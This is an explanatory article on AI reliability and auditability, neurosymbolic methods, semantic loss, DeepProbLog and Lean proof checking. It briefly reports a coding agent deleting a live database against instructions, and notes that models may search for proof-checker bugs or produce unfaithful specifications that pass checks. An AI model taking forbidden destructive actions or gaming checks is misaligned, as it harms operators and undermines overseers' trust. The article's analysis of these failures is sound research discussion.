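# Neurosymbolic AI and collaborative memory as approaches to reliability in AI systems

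## What reliability and auditability mean for an AI system

Neurosymbolic AI and collaborative memory are two proposals for making AI systems more reliable and easier to audit. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit rules, logic or proof checkers. Collaborative memory gives several AI agents a shared, lasting store of information that records where each item came from. Supporters of both complain that current systems make mistakes that nobody can foresee or later explain with certainty. Reliability is how dependably a system does what people require of it across repeated runs, changed inputs and long tasks. Auditability is whether someone else can later establish what the system did, what information it used and which steps it took.

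### Networks, agents and symbolic programs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on examples rather than writing rules for the task. The training procedure measures how far the network's output is from the desired output and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the difference. The result often works very well, but nobody can tell from the weights how the network will handle an input unlike the examples, so developers have to test it.

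A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment from the words so far; the surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Training favours likely continuations, which can be false, so a model sometimes produces a perfectly formatted reference to an article that does not exist. Such errors are usually called hallucinations. The software also tends to pick fragments partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer now and a wrong one a minute later. Switching off the randomness reduces this variation but does not eliminate it. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, attribute the remaining variation to factors such as rounding in parallel arithmetic and the load on the provider's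 servers.

An agent is a language model that acts over many steps. It calls tools (such as a web search, a database or a payment system), reads the results, and uses them to choose its next action. Each action changes the situation for the next, so an early mistake can lead to conditions the builders never tested. An agent's mistakes can also do more damage than a chatbot's wrong sentence. Replit's coding agent, for example, deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

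A symbolic program applies stated rules to explicit symbols. Examples include tax calculators and the expert systems of the 1980s, which chained together hundreds of "if this, then that" rules supplied by specialists. Symbolic programs also make mistakes, since a rule can be wrong or miss a case, but an engineer can find the faulty rule and work out where else it will give wrong results. These programs are rigid, though, because somebody has to write the rules, and an input that fits none of them gets no useful answer.

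### The parts of reliability

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies an established engineering definition of reliability to AI. A reliable system performs its intended function dependably, for a stated period and under stated conditions, with evidence to show it. On this view, "the chatbot is reliable" means very little until someone specifies what counts as a failure and what range of use the claim covers. If the operator changes the prompt, the model or a tool, tests of the old configuration may no longer apply. A system can also fail without any part being broken. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

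Most tests of AI systems report average accuracy, the share of tasks the system gets right. Rabanser and colleagues measure four other properties that accuracy does not show.

Consistency is whether repeated runs of the same task end the same way. The researchers run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, and score the task (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, and so does an agent that fails every time; three successes in five score 0.04. The formula separates consistency from accuracy. Two agents can both be right 60% of the time, but if one always solves the same 60 tasks in a hundred, its operator can learn which 40 not to give it. An agent with a 60% chance on every task has no such pattern to learn. With only five runs per task, the score somewhat overstates the consistency of erratic agents, since one that succeeds at random half the time would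 average 0.2, not 0. Separate scores cover whether the agent takes similar actions, in a similar order and at a similar cost.

The researchers measure robustness by dividing accuracy under altered conditions by ordinary accuracy, and they cap the ratio at 1. To alter the conditions, they make tools fail, rename database fields, change date formats and reword the instructions without changing their meaning.

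Predictability is whether users can tell in advance, or at least at the time, that an answer is likely to be wrong. After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. Good calibration means that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is whether successes get higher confidence than failures. An agent that is right on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help users find the wrong answers.

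The researchers call the last part safety, by which they deliberately mean only the limit on the harm of an error. Its score is 1 minus the product of the probability of breaking a constraint and the average severity of the breach. They keep it out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99 times and causes a catastrophe on the hundredth would still have a good average.

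They applied these measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running every task five times. One set had 165 open-ended tasks that required web research and file handling; the other had 26 simulated customer service requests to an airline. Over those 24 months accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on the open-ended ones. Calibration improved and recent models broke fewer rules, but consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but some did worse when an instruction was reworded, roughly the reverse of what one would expect from ordinary software.

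The study used only two sets of tasks and a small sample of 26, and another language model graded safety. The newest models it tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. One could also object that the distinction is temporary, since a model that was always right would also be perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this at 100% accuracy but deny that the argument holds at any lower level. Their reply seems correct, for the reason illustrated by the two imaginary agents above.

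### The arithmetic of long tasks

If a task takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of what happened before, and a single failed step ruins the task, then the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, the chance of success is about 90% for ten steps, 50% for 69 steps and 37% for a hundred. To finish a hundred-step task nine times in ten, an agent needs about 99.9% per step. The difference between 99% and 99.9% would be hard to detect on an ordinary test, but it decides whether the system is usable for a hundred-step task.

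The calculation assumes that errors are never corrected. If the agent detects and repairs a share *c* of its errors, an error rate of *e* per step falls to *e*(1 − *c*). Repairing nine in ten errors reduces a 1% rate to 0.1%, and the hundred-step task then succeeds about 90% of the time instead of 37%. An agent that regularly completes hundreds of steps therefore need not be almost perfect at each one. But it must be able to tell its bad steps from its good ones, which is close to what discrimination measures, and progress on discrimination has been uneven. The errors must also be reversible. An agent can repeat a failed search in a few seconds, but it may not be able to recover a payment sent to the wrong account.

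The other doubtful assumption is that agents fail independently. Pan and colleagues point to experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so one cannot simply multiply their separate reliabilities. In a chain of steps, shared failures do less damage than independent failures would, because if the same 1% of tasks defeat every step, the other 99% get through. But shared failures make cross-checks less effective. Two independent agents that each err 1% of the time will both be wrong in one case in ten thousand, while two agents that err on the same cases will both be wrong in one case in a hundred. Part of the appeal of a symbolic check is that it works differently enough from a neural network to miss different errors.

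### Errors in the strongest current models

The newest models still make mistakes on tasks that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published on November 24, 2026, tested 18 of them on 544 such tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped into families of four related prompts. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related prompts. The highest consistency score was 92.4%, which *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

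That fall is about what we would expect from independent errors, since four independent tries at 97% all succeed 88.5% of the time. The fall would be smaller if the errors were concentrated in a few families that the models could never solve. Given four chances, the top five models got at least one answer right in every family, so the failures seem to be scattered errors on tasks the models can do. These results are a limited guide to everyday use because the designers picked prompts partly for how surprising a failure would be, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception.

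Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, presents results that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned before the US midterms. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date on some stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Repeating a question will not expose an outdated answer, because a chatbot can consistently give last year's deadline.

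The reported rates are worse for agents. Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026) describes a test of 12 models over 53,100 runs in which even the best agents failed nearly four tasks in ten, with safety failures in 15.7% of attempts.

### What an auditor needs

If an airline's agent refuses a refund and the customer complains a month later, an auditor will want to see the request as the agent received it, the version of the refund policy it retrieved, the booking record the database returned, the action it took, and the model and instructions in use that day. The refusal is auditable if the records show all of this, whether or not it was correct. Running the agent again is no substitute for these records, because an agent that approves the same refund three times in five may well approve it for the auditor after refusing the customer.

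Interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computation produces its output, would help with part of an audit. But even a complete account of the network would not show which policy document the search tool returned on a particular day. An auditor can also often establish what happened without understanding how the network works.

If asked why it refused, the agent will generate a fluent reason, perhaps that the fare was non-refundable. But it produces that reason by the same process of continuing text, so the reason can be plausible without describing what led to the refusal. A faithful explanation describes the computation that produced the output. Pan and colleagues contrast expert systems, whose inference rules an engineer could inspect, with the reasoning traces of language models, the intermediate text that a model writes on the way to an answer. Such a trace can be unfaithful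 even when the answer is right. They count a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure. By the same standard, a system that detects a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a person has behaved reliably.

A log may not be enough for an audit. If it lists times and tool names but omits the text that the tools returned, nobody can establish what information the agent acted on. If the agent can edit the log, nobody should trust it. For agents that keep information between sessions, Pan and colleagues want operators to record each stored item's provenance (where it came from) and authority (what standing it has). Auditability does not prevent failures by itself. Records make a system more reliable only if somebody reads them and fixes the causes of the failures they show.

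### The two proposals

Researchers in neurosymbolic AI want to combine the learning ability of neural networks with the explicit steps of symbolic programs. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, lists reliability and accountability among the field's aims. Artur d'Avila Garcez, a computer scientist at City St George's, University of London, makes the boldest case for neurosymbolic AI.

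d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, locates the trouble in the network's arithmetic. A network computes with approximate quantities and feeds each result into the next calculation, so errors accumulate, and a small change in the wording of a question can end in a contradictory answer. The remedy is a cycle. Developers train a network for a while, extract symbolic rules that describe what it has learned, reason with those rules, put the corrected knowledge back into the network and train further. Once the rules exist, a chain such as "A implies B, B implies C, C implies D" holds over any number of steps, because applying a rule adds no new error. From a network that has learned to compare towers of blocks one might extract the rule that a tower greater than a second one is also greater than any third tower that the second exceeds, and this rule covers towers of any height. In an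 essay for The Conversation, d'Avila Garcez writes that the approach "should create an AI that will never hallucinate".

In the terms of the arithmetic above, this would raise *p* to 1 for every step of inference, but it would not make the rules true. The comparison of towers is an easy case because "greater than" has no exceptions. The same essay also uses the rule that if it is raining, everything outside is normally wet, and "normally" allows for exceptions. A conclusion that depends on a hundred rules, each true 99% of the time, is as fragile as a hundred-step task, even if a program applies the rules exactly. d'Avila Garcez partly addresses this by attaching confidence values to rules and measuring how closely the extracted rules match the network. But a close match to the network does not show that the rules are true of the world, and he calls extracting rules from large language models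 "a daunting task, if not impossible". He proposes extracting them from small parts of a network during training instead. "Never hallucinate" is therefore a forecast that depends on a step he regards as the field's main bottleneck. A more modest design avoids the bottleneck by leaving the language model as it is and having a symbolic program check its output.

Collaborative memory addresses a different problem: an agent's findings about a task usually sit in the text of its current session, and much of that is lost when the session ends or another agent takes over. Agents instead write their findings to a shared store that all of them can read, and each entry records who wrote it, when and from which source. This is meant to reduce contradictions between agents, deliver a correction to all of them at once, and let an auditor trace a bad action to the entry behind it. Such a store might have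 spared the technician by marking the outdated maintenance procedure as replaced, but it could equally have passed one agent's misreading of the manual to every other agent in the workshop.

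## What makes a system neurosymbolic

A neurosymbolic system uses both a neural network and a symbolic component, such as a logic solver, planner or proof checker, to learn or to produce its output. Researchers apply the term to small networks that learn to follow a single logical rule, and some also apply it to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* calls the definition "blurry" and quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing advocate of the approach, on "a very large universe" of such systems.

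What counts as evidence for neurosymbolic AI depends on how broadly the term is defined. A definition that includes any language model with a calculator also includes most AI products on sale, among them many of the agents whose failures made people look for an alternative. If the term covers only systems built on formal logic, most of the evidence comes from small, purpose-built programs, and some of the best-known successes may be excluded.

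### Ways of joining networks and symbols

Henry Kautz, a computer scientist, described six patterns in a lecture published in 2022. His notation shows which part contains or feeds the other.

- Symbolic-Neuro-Symbolic: a network takes in symbols and puts out symbols, as in machine translation.
- Symbolic[Neuro]: a symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go grandmaster, searches a tree of legal moves and uses networks to pick the promising ones.
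- Neuro|Symbolic: a network passes its output to a symbolic program. In a system by Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher, a network recognises the objects in a picture and a program then works out, say, whether the ball is behind the cube.
- Neuro:Symbolic→Neuro: developers build rules into the training of a network. Semantic loss, a penalty for breaking a rule, is an example.
- Neuro_{Symbolic}: rules shape the network itself. Logic tensor networks turn logical sentences into numerical operations on degrees of truth.
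- Neuro[Symbolic]: the network carries out symbolic reasoning internally, as in differentiable theorem provers, where each step of a proof is also a network operation.

The category Symbolic-Neuro-Symbolic includes every language model, since text consists of symbols. Neuro_{Symbolic} has no settled meaning. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, take it to mean building a network from logical rules, while Mättas and colleagues take it to mean a network whose predictions must fit a fixed symbolic scheme.

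The survey by Mättas and colleagues classifies systems more practically, by what passes between the neural and symbolic parts and what happens to it. In extraction, the network produces a formal object that a program can use, as when Mao's network turns a picture into a list of objects. Constraints can be applied during training, as with semantic loss. A symbolic program can execute or check what a network proposes: in Logic-LM, a language model translates a puzzle into logical formulas and a solver computes the answer. Rules can also restrict the output at run time, as when Ctrl-G makes a language model fill a gap in a text with words that meet stated conditions. In AlphaGo, a solver calls a network. AlphaGeometry, DeepMind's geometry program, loops between a language model that suggests additions to the diagram and a deduction engine that derives what follows, until it reaches a proof.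 The survey also has categories for certified checking, for audit and human revision, and for plain tool use.

The categories overlap, and specialists classify the same system differently. DeepProbLog is a logic programming language whose programs can call neural networks. Mättas and colleagues list it as a solver that calls a network, which corresponds to Symbolic[Neuro]. De Smet and De Raedt place their whole framework, including DeepProbLog, closer to Neuro|Symbolic. The practical list is more useful for judging reliability because it at least shows whether the system still uses a symbolic component when it answers.

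### A formal definition

De Smet and De Raedt complain of an "alphabet soup" of systems and propose one formula for what these systems compute. It starts from an interpretation, written ω, which is one complete assignment of values to all the symbols. For a sentence φ, the logic function *l*(φ, ω) is, in the simplest case, 1 if ω makes the sentence true and 0 if it does not. The belief function *b*(φ, ω) is a score for ω, usually a probability, that comes from a neural network. Neurosymbolic inference means computing

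*F*(φ) = ∫ *l*(φ, ω) · *b*(φ, ω) d*m*(ω).

The formula multiplies the logical value of each interpretation by its score and adds up the results. The integral and the measure *m* allow for infinitely many interpretations, for instance when a symbol stands for a temperature. If there are finitely many, the integral is an ordinary sum.

Take two images of handwritten digits, A and B, and the sentence "A plus B equals 3". The network gives A a 0.9 probability of being a 1 and a 0.1 probability of being a 2. For B, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8.

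| A | B | Belief | Is the sum 3? | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.74, the probability that the sum is 3. Computer scientists call this kind of calculation weighted model counting. Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that misreading A does not change the probability of misreading B. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) stress in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that this is a modelling choice and that other systems represent such dependencies.

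The logic function can allow degrees of truth, as in fuzzy logic. Two systems can both satisfy the definition and still give different results for the same inputs. De Smet and De Raedt use the sentence "happiness requires coffee or a publication". Suppose happiness is fully true, while coffee and a publication each have the value 0.5. One common fuzzy logic adds the two values, which makes the sentence completely true. If the same values are independent probabilities, the chance of having at least one of the two is 0.75.

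De Smet and De Raedt list 26 systems that fit the formula, though they argue this in detail for only seven. The formula covers inference but not learning. It does not strictly require a neural network, and without one it describes an older field, statistical relational AI. It also permits systems in which a network determines what the symbols mean, and De Smet and De Raedt concede that this reopens the debate over what is "really symbolic". The definition is therefore useful for comparing systems that everyone already accepts as neurosymbolic, but it does not settle which systems should count.

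### How a sum can train a digit reader

A DeepProbLog program for adding the digits shown in two images has two lines. One defines a network that reads an image and returns a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The other defines the sum of two images as the sum of their digits. In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) train the network on pairs of images labelled only with their sum, not with the individual digits.

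Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the probabilities that A is a 1 or a 2, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the same probabilities for B. The probability of the correct sum is *P* = *a*₁*b*₂ + *a*₂*b*₁ = 0.74. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, here −ln *P*, which is about 0.30 and would be zero if the network were certain of a pair that adds up to 3. A slight rise in *a*₁ raises *P* by *b*₂ = 0.8 times as much, while a rise in *a*₂ raises it by only *b*₁ = 0.2 times as much. The addition rule therefore favors reading image A as a 1, since raising *a*₁ slightly reduces the loss four times as much as raising *a*₂ by the same amount.

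To pass this preference on to the network's adjustable weights, the program uses the chain rule of calculus. For any weight θ,

dLoss/dθ = (dLoss/d*P*) × Σ (∂*P*/∂*pᵢ*) × (∂*pᵢ*/∂θ),

where the *pᵢ* are the network's output probabilities. The logic program supplies ∂*P*/∂*pᵢ*, such as the 0.8 above, and ordinary neural network training supplies ∂*pᵢ*/∂θ.

Reading the pair as 1 and 2 accounts for 0.72 of the 0.74, or 97.3%. With the usual output layer, the training step therefore has the same effect as giving the network a target probability of 0.973 both for A being a 1 and for B being a 2. The network had assigned these readings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, so the correction is larger for B, the less certain reading.

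This works because the network already favoured the correct digits. If it had favoured 2 and 1, the same label would have strengthened the mistake, and training on other pairs, such as two 1s labelled 2, would have had to correct it. Once the network can read digits, programmers can use it for other tasks. The program for longer numbers in *DeepProbLog* (2018) changes only the logic, multiplying the number read so far by ten and adding the next digit, so the network needs no further training.

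Neural networks can be trained together with logic, although Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. One reason to think so is that training needs quantities that change smoothly, while a logical sentence is either true or false. DeepProbLog avoids this problem by using the probability of a sentence, which does change smoothly. Marra and colleagues add that the symbolic part need not be smooth. In abductive learning, for example, a logic program finds which symbols would be consistent with the observations, and the network then trains on those symbols as if they were ordinary labels.

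### A rule that is only a penalty

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, use nearly the same arithmetic to a different end. They leave the network as it is and add a term to its loss:

total loss = existing loss + *w* × semantic loss.

The semantic loss is proportional to the negative log of the probability that a network's outputs satisfy a rule. Suppose a classifier has separate outputs for "cat" and "dog", and the rule is that exactly one must be true. If the outputs are 0.9 and 0.2, the probability of exactly one is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the penalty is about 0.30. These are the same numbers as in the digit example. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, note that semantic loss and DeepProbLog compute the training signal in essentially the same way.

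After training, DeepProbLog still uses its rule for addition to compute every answer from the digits. The penalty applies only during training and leaves an ordinary network that may or may not obey the rule. Even during training, the network can violate the rule if doing so reduces the rest of the loss enough to offset the penalty, and the weight *w* determines how large that reduction must be.

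Xu and colleagues tested the penalty on a network trained to find the shortest path between two points on a four-by-four grid with some connections missing. The rule was that the output must be a valid path. Adding the penalty raised the share of valid paths on test examples from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share of completely correct answers from 5.6% to 28.5%. That is a large improvement from one extra term, but about 30% of the outputs still broke a rule that a short program could have checked. Marra and colleagues describe this as the difference between encouraging compliance and enforcing it.

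The penalty needs no labels, so it can also be used on unlabelled pictures. It falls to zero when the classifier is certain of either animal, right or wrong, so it trains the network to make confident predictions. With only 100 labelled digits, adding the penalty raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. Most of that gain did not depend on logic, since a standard method that rewards confident predictions reached 96.3%. With all the labels available, the penalty made practically no difference.

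### The cost of exact calculation

The digit example had four interpretations. With all ten digits there would be a hundred, and with *n* images there would be 10ⁿ. Two ten-digit numbers take 20 images, so they have 10²⁰ interpretations, which would take about 3,000 years to list at a billion per second.

DeepProbLog and semantic loss avoid the list by compiling the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications that computes shared parts only once. This works well for column-by-column addition because only a carry passes from one column to the next. For the rule that exactly one of *n* outputs must be true, Xu and colleagues reduce the work from about *n*² steps to about *n*. Running a circuit takes time proportional to its size, but for some rules the circuit grows exponentially. A general shortcut is unlikely because weighted model counting is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard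 as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. With known methods, even finding one solution can take exponential time.

Large problems therefore call for approximation, and Marra and colleagues review several methods. A program can sample some of the interpretations instead of adding up all of them, which makes the training signal noisy. It can also compute upper and lower bounds and tighten them until time runs out. In the digit example, it might stop at "between 0.70 and 0.78", a range that is guaranteed to contain the exact result but may be too wide to act on. Developers can instead train a second network to predict the result, as in a method called A-NeSI. This is fast, but its accuracy depends on another network, which is a drawback if the logic was meant to reduce reliance on networks. They can also simplify the calculation during training and use an exact solver afterwards,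 so that the approximation affects only the training signal.

In *REASON*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026) timed six neurosymbolic systems and found that the symbolic and probabilistic parts took between 35% and 64% of the running time. In AlphaGeometry, these parts took 63.8% of the time but did only 19.3% of the arithmetic, because graphics chips handle the regular arithmetic of networks much better than the branching of logic. Ctrl-G needed more than five minutes on a desktop graphics card for one task. The percentages depend heavily on the network. The symbolic share rose from 35% to 66% when the researchers gave LINC, a logical reasoning system, a smaller language model. They propose a special chip that would run such systems 12 to 50 times faster, which would help a great deal in practice but would not stop exponential growth.

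Symbolic methods are not always slow. Marra and colleagues point out that modern logic solvers can handle problems with millions of variables. Many recent systems also never compute the full sum. One could force a language model with a proof checker into De Smet and De Raedt's formula by treating possible proofs as the interpretations, so that the total is the chance that one attempt passes. But such a system doesn't need the total, because it only has to find one proof that the checker accepts.

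### Language models that use tools

Mättas and colleagues require a neurosymbolic system to have a symbolic representation with defined operations that constrain, check or otherwise take part in training or inference. Language models now routinely call calculators, run code and retrieve documents, but tool use alone does not meet this requirement. A model that uses tools qualifies if it produces a typed object, such as a query, a program or a machine-readable proof, and an explicit operator executes or checks it.

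By this rule, a database query qualifies, and so does a program that the model writes and runs. Retrieving documents does not qualify, because the search tool returns text, the model continues from it, and nothing executes or checks the result. A step-by-step argument in ordinary English does not qualify either. The calculator is a borderline case. Mättas and colleagues treat function calls as background by default, but "17 × 23" is a formal expression and the calculator executes it, so it seems to satisfy their rule as written.

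The rule is therefore broader than it looks, since any coding agent that runs its own tests satisfies it. Because the rule covers training, it may also include models that answer without using tools. Marra and colleagues report that developers of the leading models use solvers and proof checkers both as a source of supervision in training and when the models answer questions. Training on such checks is partly symbolic, but if the model then answers without tools, it has no symbolic component to catch mistakes, just like a network trained with semantic loss.

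Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, take a much broader view. RAIL stands for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning, and each is a scale:

- Reasoning runs from the implicit pattern-matching of a network to formal logic.
- Assurances concern how firmly a system meets stated requirements, from no requirements in training to verification by design.
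- Interfacing is about whether people and programs can read and change what the system works with.
- Learning runs from systems whose knowledge people wrote by hand to systems that learn from data alone, and beyond these to systems that revise their own rules.

On this view, the symbolic component can be any computer program, including one that a language model uses as a tool. The framework also includes networks constrained by physical laws and the "glue code" that companies write around their models.

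D'Avila Garcez and Luis Lamb, who co-wrote the RAIL paper, also wrote the stricter definition that De Smet and De Raedt adopt, which requires a "principled" integration of network learning with logical reasoning. The two positions do not quite contradict each other, since a scale can include weak cases and rank them low. Scales can also separate qualities that a yes-or-no label would mix. Chiatti and colleagues credit AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, with strong assurances because the proof checker Lean verifies its proofs, but they add that AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposed a particular intermediate step. For language models with tools, they warn that a tool that works correctly does not help if the model picks the wrong tool or misreads the result. They admit that the scales are only qualitative so far, so two engineers could place the same system differently with no way to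 show that either is wrong.

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus concludes that Claude Code is neurosymbolic because its leaked source code contains a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points inside a deterministic loop, which he considers classical symbolic AI. But practically all software consists of branches and loops, including the software that picks the next fragment of text for the simplest chatbot, so if ordinary control code is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, the term excludes almost nothing.

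In a footnote, Belle and Marcus ask whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver, and they leave the question open. The two differ in that a solver searches for a solution that meets stated conditions, while an interpreter runs whatever procedure the model wrote, even a wrong one. The conditions given to the solver can be wrong too, but they are usually shorter than a program and easier for a person to compare with what they wanted.

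The breadth of the term also affects the field's dispute with its critics. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, told Nature in an article reprinted by Scientific American that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Sutton is known for arguing that methods based on search and learning eventually beat hand-written knowledge. Yet AlphaGo's search through legal moves is symbolic in Kautz's scheme, so Sutton and Marcus could both cite AlphaGo in support of their views, and part of their disagreement is about what to call it.

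The definitions often agree about today's leading systems. AlphaProof is neurosymbolic under the survey's rule, the RAIL view and Marcus's definition. Claude Code is too, but it meets the survey's rule because it executes code, and Marcus's definition because of the code that controls it. The definitions disagree about a chatbot that only looks things up, which would count under the RAIL view because it uses a tool, but not under the survey's rule.

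On the broad view, Replit's agent, which deleted a live database, was also neurosymbolic, because it was a language model that issued formal commands for a program to execute. If Claude Code's successes count in favour of neurosymbolic AI, that deletion has to count against it. The agent lacked a component that compared the command with a requirement before executing it, and a system can be neurosymbolic in this broad sense with or without one.

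Marcus also claims that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. The leaked file shows that the symbolic code exists, but not how much it contributes. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus calls the approach only "a starting point" and says that a good hybrid depends on choosing the right tools for a given job. To find out whether Anthropic chose well, someone would have to run the same language model on the same tasks with and without the symbolic parts.

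## What a symbolic check can guarantee

The usual neurosymbolic remedy for accidents like the Replit deletion is to add a program that checks each command before the system carries it out. The claim that neurosymbolic systems can offer guarantees depends on such checks. The argument has four premises:

1. The specification, a formal statement of what an output or action must satisfy, captures what people want.
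2. The system correctly translates the input and the output into the terms of the specification.
3. The checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts an output that violates the specification.
4. The system acts on exactly the output that the checker accepted.

If all four premises hold, no accepted output violates what people want. This is true even if the language model is erratic or badly trained, because none of the premises depends on the model's quality. The conclusion also covers every output, whereas a test of a thousand cases only supports a claim about similar cases.

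Mathematicians can prove the premise that a checker is sound, but not the premise that a specification captures what people want. That proof would need a statement of those wishes in logic, and none exists until someone writes the specification.

The argument also leaves open how often the system will give an answer. A checker that rejects every output is sound. A checker is complete if it never rejects an output that satisfies the specification. For many properties of software, no checker that always finishes can be both sound and complete. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a proof that no procedure can correctly answer, for every possible program, a yes-or-no question about what the program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs. A sound checker for such a property must therefore reject some good programs or sometimes run forever.

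### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs that a computer can check. Suppose a language model has to prove that adding 2 to an even number gives another even number.

1. A person defines "even" (a number *n* is even if *n* = 2*k* for some whole number *k*) and states the theorem.
2. The model proposes a proof: if *n* = 2*k*, then *k* + 1 is the whole number that shows *n* + 2 to be even.
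3. Lean expands the proposal into a complete derivation, in which every step applies one of a fixed set of rules.
4. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks each step. Since 2(*k* + 1) = *n* + 2, it accepts the proof. If the model had proposed *k* + 2, the result would have been *n* + 4, and the kernel would have rejected it.

The kernel checks a proof the same way however the model produced it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. A rejection shows only that this proof fails, and the theorem may still be true.

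The division of labour also works at a very large scale. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code library behind the Signal messaging protocol, including forward secrecy, which means roughly that someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. Anyone relying on the result has to trust those 26,000 lines and Lean itself, but does not need to check the proof by hand.

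The kernel could still contain a bug. A human mathematician would be unlikely to find it by accident, but a model that tries thousands of proofs and keeps whatever passes is in effect searching for one. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that people now consider this possibility when they discuss new Lean proofs. So far this is more a reason to add a second, independent check than to doubt the results.

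Soundness is a much bigger problem when the checker is another language model. Models can write specifications for Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct, but some of those specifications accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study in which language models acting as judges missed a quarter of such faults.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

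A sound checker will accept a valid proof of a useless theorem. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, give an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. Its designers asked a language model to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The model declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Because anything follows logically from an impossible assumption, the false claim became provable. All the specially trained translators in the benchmark made silent changes of this kind, and the ones that were best at translating correct statements made them most often.

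Such mistranslations seem to be common. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent translated graduate-level mathematical statements into Lean, and 89.5% of the translations compiled but only 60.5% were faithful. An unfaithful translation can still compile because the compiler catches only malformed statements.

With software, the model may also describe a different program from the one in use. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a database that runs on several machines, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude essentially returned the textbook description of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. The model's description of ZooKeeper, a similar program, kept old votes that the real code overwrites. Across the leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with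 the code.

Formalisation can still find real bugs despite these failures. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude translate one of the company's own programs into Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes out of it. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real. An engineer can reproduce a bug in the original program even if the translation was unfaithful, but the value of a proof that there are no bugs depends on a faithful translation. Keles similarly argues that a bug report claims that one failure exists, while a proof makes a claim about all cases, so a mistake in any unproved part can undermine the whole claim.

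Several partial remedies exist. For mathematics, a program called a comparator can check that a model proved the theorem it was asked to prove. When Anthropic had Claude formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a comparator confirmed that the statement matched the one already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. This works because mathematicians had already agreed on a formal statement, which rarely exists for something like a company's refund policy. For software, engineers can translate the code into a formal model with a fixed program instead of a language model. They can also run the formal model and the real program on the same random inputs and compare the results, which catches some mistakes with little effort but does not prove that the two always agree.

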